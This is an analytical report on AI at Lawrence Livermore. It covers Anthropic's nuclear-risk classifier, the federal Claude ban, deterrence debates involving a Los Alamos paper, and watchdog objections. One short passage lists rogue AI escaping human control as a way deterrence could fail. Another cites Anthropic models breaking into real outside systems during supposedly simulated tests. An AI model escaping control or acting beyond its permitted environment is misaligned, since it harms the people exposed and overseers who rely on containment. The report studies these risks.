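Anthropic found false alarms when it began using the classifier on a portion of Claude's real traffic. Events in the Middle East had led more people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as discussions of the news. The classifier also caught harmful test questions from Anthropic's red team, whose members did not know it was running. Anthropic said the classifier worked well in real use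 but did not publish detection or false-alarm rates for that use.

A sceptic could say that all this makes people feel safer without protecting them much. NNSA has not disclosed the results of its tests of Claude, so outsiders cannot tell whether the models could help someone build a weapon. If they could not, the classifier guards against a danger that barely exists. But if they could, missing one harmful question in 20 could be a serious weakness, because a determined person can rephrase a question and try again.

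Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, has made a broader complaint that supports this suspicion. In a statement published by the institute, she said that "vague claims of capabilities" were replacing proven ways of evaluating military and other critical systems. She was not discussing the classifier, but a company's report on a few hundred artificial prompts, checked by its partner in the project, falls well short of the independent testing she wants.

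The classifier can be useful without stopping everyone. A person trying to develop a weapon would probably ask many questions, and each gives the classifier another chance to detect them. It also works alongside Claude's other safeguards, and a false alarm does little harm if a second check corrects it. Most importantly, weapons experts gave Anthropic useful advice through the project without revealing secrets. Anthropic planned to share its approach with other AI companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Based on the public evidence, the classifier seems to be a sensible extra safeguard, but how much it reduces the risk is unknown.

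Livermore's part in the project is undocumented. Anthropic thanked "DOE national laboratories" without naming any. Livermore has the relevant expertise, but so do Los Alamos and Sandia.

### The risks of relying on a supplier

Trump's order to stop using Claude came less than eight months after Anthropic announced that all of Livermore would have it. The cause was a disagreement between Anthropic and the Pentagon, in which Livermore had no evident part. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that Claude had performed badly at the laboratory.

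Both sides had reasonable concerns. The government did not want a company to decide how it could use an important tool, and the Justice Department told a court that Anthropic's terms of service had become "unacceptable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Officials Fire Back at Anthropic Over AI Tool Ban* (2026). Anthropic wanted to keep its say over uses it considered dangerous. A laboratory that depends on both the government and Anthropic can lose access to the company's models because of either position.

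Switching suppliers would not remove the problem. When it signed its agreement with the laboratories, OpenAI promised to review nuclear security uses. After the break with Anthropic, Altman said that OpenAI's own agreement with the Pentagon prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Anthropic wanted similar limits, although the two companies may differ over how to enforce them.

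A supplier can also lose permission to offer a particular model. In June 2026 the government restricted Anthropic's latest Claude models because of cybersecurity concerns and lifted the restrictions several weeks later, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). These restrictions were separate from the February order.

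The State Department was better prepared than most agencies. Its internal chatbot already used several companies' models, so it could remove Claude and keep the service running. Livermore could also switch models for writing and programming. If a model runs on a government machine, the supplier cannot simply switch it off, but a government ban could still force the laboratory to stop using it.

Replacing a model in scientific work is harder, because researchers who have tested a procedure with one model cannot assume that another will behave the same way. They would need to repeat the tests, and for weapons research they might also need approval to install the replacement on a classified network.

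## What Budil and Spears say about AI, deterrence and risk

The dispute over Claude was about who decides how the government may use a company's AI. Budil has mostly spoken publicly about the reverse problem of how the government can influence a technology that companies own. She wants the national laboratories to be closely involved in developing it. Spears agrees, but puts more weight on speed and on competition with China.

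### Budil's case for involving the laboratories

Budil has made this argument at least three times. The first was in an interview at the AI+ Expo in Washington in early June 2025, for Scripps News' *How AI is playing a major role in national security* (2025). She repeated it in an undated episode of AI or Not, recorded after Genesis began in November 2025 and probably before El Capitan lost first place in June 2026. The most recent was in her Scientific American interview of 16 June 2026.

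Budil says that powerful technologies usually emerge from government-funded research, but that private investors have paid for most of the recent progress in AI. She thinks people who work in the public interest should also be examining the technology, though she does not accuse the companies of acting badly. Staff at a national security laboratory, she says, are used to thinking about how things could go wrong. Livermore employs specialists in biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, space and cyber security, who can judge how an adversary might use a new model. She therefore wants the laboratories to work with AI companies as peers, and not just buy from them.

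Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, was more optimistic about the same facts. Testifying alongside Budil in February 2025, he called private investment in AI one of the country's big strategic advantages, according to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript.

Budil is cautious about regulation but does not rule it out. She told the podcast she was not sure the answer was "regulation per se". She told Scripps News she preferred taking part in the process to "regulating up front", with guardrails only where a model could do real public harm. A year later she said perhaps the country could not wait for new rules.

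Budil's argument works best for weapons, where companies need help from government experts, as Anthropic did with the nuclear classifier. But expertise lets a laboratory influence companies, not compel them. She said that companies "sometimes" bring their newest models to Livermore's researchers for early access. A company can choose not to, or can release a model despite a laboratory's warning. When the government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it used legal powers that no laboratory has. Involvement and regulation are not really alternatives, because a law requiring early access would strengthen the role Budil wants.

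Livermore also has its own interests. It wants the companies' models, and the companies want its scientific data and feedback. Budil described this as a "win-win relationship", and she admitted on the podcast that her view of the laboratories' role might be "a little biased". Researchers who hope to get a company's next model early have some reason to keep their criticism friendly. This is a reason to take their advice but give someone else the final say. Their expertise also has limits, since weapons scientists have no special insight into questions such as whether AI will put people out of work.

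### Is AGI around the corner?

The podcast's host, Pamela Isom, asked Budil whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) was real or hype. Budil said the claim that it was "around the corner" was hype. She said models had become much smarter, but they did not think as people do and could not match human discovery and creative work. The brain runs on 20 watts, while companies are planning data centres that use a gigawatt, and she took this as a sign that people do something fundamentally different. She doubted that larger models and more data would be enough, but added that they might be and that she was not an expert.

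The part about discovery has held up worst. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. AI was not mainly finding counterexamples, which made up a smaller share of its results than of human mathematicians'.

Expert forecasts of the timing differ. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. The researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published the same month. Budil may still be right about the timing, but "hype" is no longer a fair description of the opposing view.

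Her other two points are harder to judge. The comparison with the brain is about efficiency, but an inefficient machine can still do the work. A gigawatt data centre also serves many users, so comparing it with one brain is misleading. It is still unclear whether scale alone is enough, because companies have also changed how they train models and now run them in large teams.

AI's success in mathematics may also be a weaker sign of its ability in Livermore's kind of science, because a computer can check a proof but a new theory in physics needs evidence from experiments. Spears discussed this at an event at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 15 December 2025, recorded in OpenAI's *Using AI to Fast-Track Scientific Breakthroughs* (2025). The Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs had asked whether models could make a leap like quantum mechanics or general relativity. Spears thought this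 would require highly skilled human use of AI for a long time, along with experiments that produced surprising results.

### AI in the nuclear deterrent

Budil explained her views on deterrence in detail in *Testimony before the Energy Subcommittee* (2025), which she submitted to a House science panel on 12 February. She wrote that the US urgently needed to modernise its warheads, delivery systems and infrastructure because Russia, China and North Korea had deployed new weapons, and that "speed and innovation must be our focus".

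Engineers normally design a device and then find out how it performs, but AI can let them start with the performance they want. Budil described a Livermore team that did this for a linear shaped charge, a conventional explosive device that makes a long, narrow cut. The team used AI-guided simulations to optimise an initial design. Livermore has also used AI to design metal alloys and to look for new explosive molecules. Budil's testimony does not describe AI designing a nuclear component.

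Budil also thinks that better scientific tools make explosive nuclear tests less necessary. In the Scripps interview, she said that 30 years of stockpile stewardship had shown no technical need to resume testing and that she would not recommend it. She credited the laboratory's tools in general, not just AI. She acknowledged that Washington might order a test for political reasons, and said that preparing one would typically take about two years, "with many caveats".

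Budil does not appear to have spoken publicly about AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The subject does not come up in her testimony, the Scripps interview, the podcast or Scientific American. The most likely place for it was a conversation at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit. NTI's event notice, *Emerging Tech & Nuclear Security*, advertised a discussion of AI and the future of the arsenal but did not mention launch decisions. The conversation probably took place in 2025, because the National Security Forum recommended it to accompany a series that autumn. Her appearance at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Demystifying Nuclear Fusion* (2026), on 1 June, was about fusion energy.

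Her silence is understandable because Livermore designs and assesses warheads, while the president decides whether to use them. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch, according to Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025).

### A warning from Los Alamos

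In her testimony, Budil treats a modernised arsenal as a reliable deterrent. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing for Los Alamos, are less sure. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, they argue that AI threatens the assumptions behind current US defence plans, and that the weapons and programmes in those plans cannot keep the country safe on their own.

Their main concern is timing, because defence planners have to guess what science will make possible over a weapon's whole life. The navy began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and the class should serve until late this century. Even a modest change to a warhead typically takes a decade. Science can now move much faster than that. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of computer predictions for the most complex proteins rose from about 14% to 32%. At that rate,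 researchers would have had to wait until the 2070s for the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold has already reached.

AI also makes it cheaper to try unlikely ideas. Generous and colleagues estimate that six mathematicians might need a year and about $1 million to produce one promising approach to breaking a code. AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidate methods in minutes for a few hundred dollars. Nearly all might fail, but an attacker needs only one that works, provided each method is cheap to check.

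The paper describes four ways in which deterrence could fail:

- An adversary finds a way to prevent the United States from retaliating.
- The United States cannot tell who attacked it, for example because a biological weapon takes effect slowly or AI-generated disinformation hides the culprit.
- A crisis escalates too quickly, or a country attacks a rival's AI infrastructure because it fears falling a few months behind.
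- An AI system escapes human control and does not respond to threats of retaliation.

For the first problem, the researchers suggest preparing a wider variety of weapons, including types that the United States developed but chose not to deploy. They admit this could start an arms race. They also want an isolated computer for studying rogue AI and an "AI Factory for Defense Science", where agents would search for new threats on a large scale.

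The argument about timing is persuasive, and the mathematical results of 2026 strengthen it. Concluding that nuclear deterrence will fail is a much bigger step. The researchers know of no AI breakthrough that could undermine US military superiority, and they say there is almost no way to forecast one. An attacker would have to disable submarines, bombers and land-based missiles at nearly the same time, and be confident enough in an untried method to risk its own destruction. The laboratories would also benefit from the investment the paper recommends.

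Still, it raises a problem that Budil's statements do not address. She and the Los Alamos researchers both want the laboratories to work faster and more closely with AI companies. Faster warhead production helps if the arsenal is ageing or too slow to adapt. It helps much less if an adversary can use AI to find the submarines that carry the warheads, or if nobody knows whom to retaliate against.

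### Spears on China and control

At the OpenAI event, Spears called China the one capable competitor in a global AI race and said the United States should win it. For him, winning means achieving the "overmatch" he wants from Genesis. A few weeks earlier, he had told Local News Matters by email that Genesis should provide "a decisive advantage in science and national security" and that the time to act was limited.

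Spears also wants the laboratories to prepare for AGI and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). He argued that if a company built such a system tomorrow, the country would gain little without supercomputers, experiments and factories ready to use it. This is sensible, because even a brilliant design needs testing and manufacturing. But he also urged OpenAI and its competitors to "push very hard", which fits awkwardly with Budil's idea that the laboratories' role is to look for what could go wrong.

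The Los Alamos paper suggests that a lead of a few months might tempt a rival to attack AI infrastructure. If so, a decisive advantage over China could itself make a crisis more likely. Spears did not discuss how China might react.

When a student asked about safety, Spears said that DOE already makes high-consequence decisions about nuclear and biological matters. He said its overlapping policy, physical and cyber security controls would remain in place, and the new AI systems would have to work within them. Budil had said in the Scripps interview that companies might worry less about the security of their models on classified networks, because those networks sit behind firewalls. She added that AI gave her few additional worries about the laboratory's own networks.

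Long experience with dangerous work is an advantage, but people can be wrong about whether a system is isolated. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real outside systems during tests meant to be simulations, because a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A classified government network has much stricter controls than a company's test environment, but Genesis is meant to link AI with supercomputers, experiments and production sites, and every new connection has to be secured.

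### Tri-Valley CAREs' objections

Tri-Valley CAREs, the local watchdog group, has published the most detailed criticism of Livermore's part in Genesis. The statement is undated but refers to events of July 2026. Its main concerns are:

- **Worker safety.** AI that helps to write safety reviews could miss a hazard, rely on outdated records or misstate a requirement, which could leave workers without the right protection.
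- **Operations.** Faster planning could put pressure on staff to run more experiments than maintenance, staffing and waste handling can support.
- **The environment.** The laboratory could adopt new materials and production methods before anyone fully understood their effects. More computing could also require more electricity, cooling water and construction.
- **Emergencies.** AI could underestimate a release of dangerous material, misread a change in the wind or delay a warning. Responders might then struggle to explain their decisions.
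- **Secrecy.** Important reasoning could depend on classified data, company software and internal model outputs that the public cannot examine.
- **Weapons work.** The laboratory could develop weapons faster while public oversight stayed as slow and limited as it is now.

The group also wants to know the cost, location and company partners of the ten Genesis projects that Livermore leads, and whether the projects have links to classified or weapons work. It argues that even basic research can strengthen the staff, facilities and computing that the weapons programme uses.

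The concern about the pace of weapons work is the most convincing. If Genesis doubled the laboratory's output as planned and outside reviewers had no extra time, they could give each decision only half as much attention. The worry about safety paperwork is also serious, because DOE aims to use Genesis to remove unnecessary procedures at hazardous sites, and a procedure can look unnecessary on paper when people have just forgotten its purpose.

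Other parts of the group's argument are weaker. The group infers that most of Livermore's AI work concerns weapons because weapons make up 89% of the laboratory's budget request, but the budget does not show how the laboratory divides its AI research. The group also gives no example of AI causing a safety problem at Livermore. People make mistakes in safety documents too, and a program that could search decades of records might find hazards they had missed. A fair test would compare error rates with and without AI.

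Budil has accepted part of the case for openness. She told the podcast that a publicly funded laboratory should explain what it does and why. She also said that Livermore's staff used to be defensive with federal officials, which she considers a mistake, and that trust and transparency with them must be "extraordinarily high". Tri-Valley CAREs is asking the laboratory to be more open with its neighbours as well.

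### What human review would have to cover

DOE and Livermore accept that AI needs human oversight and careful validation, as Tri-Valley CAREs acknowledges. Speaking about research rather than nuclear launches, Spears said at the OpenAI event that "humans are always in the loop" because so much of the laboratory's work is high-consequence. He said people would verify and criticise the results and decide what to do next.

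Tri-Valley CAREs wants clear standards for when staff may use AI, independent checks, a record of the uncertainty in each result, and someone accountable if AI-assisted advice is wrong. Neither Budil nor Spears has publicly set out such rules.

In December 2025 Spears hoped that within a year Genesis would have hundreds or thousands of agents running complicated work for weeks at a time, across whole facilities. He also wants AI to work out which defects matter on the self-correcting 3D printers that the laboratory is developing. A person "in the loop" could be someone who approves every step or someone who sets the goals and reviews the results, but only the second role would be possible with such systems.

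Good review also depends on experienced reviewers. Spears said that models were impressive at handling complicated physics but "really terrible" at evaluating their own results. In one example, a model presented plots that were only noise, which he recognised because he had spent years doing this kind of work himself. Another member of the audience asked how future scientists would learn to recognise such errors if AI took over the basic tasks, a pressing question for a laboratory with so many recent recruits. Spears said that the field did not yet have an answer.

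Spears pointed out that scientists have "an answer in the back of the book", because they can check a model against an experiment. They can do this for a fusion capsule, but not for a complete nuclear weapon unless explosive testing resumes. Neither Budil nor Spears has said how much other evidence an AI-assisted conclusion would need before the director could use it in the annual assessment of the stockpile.
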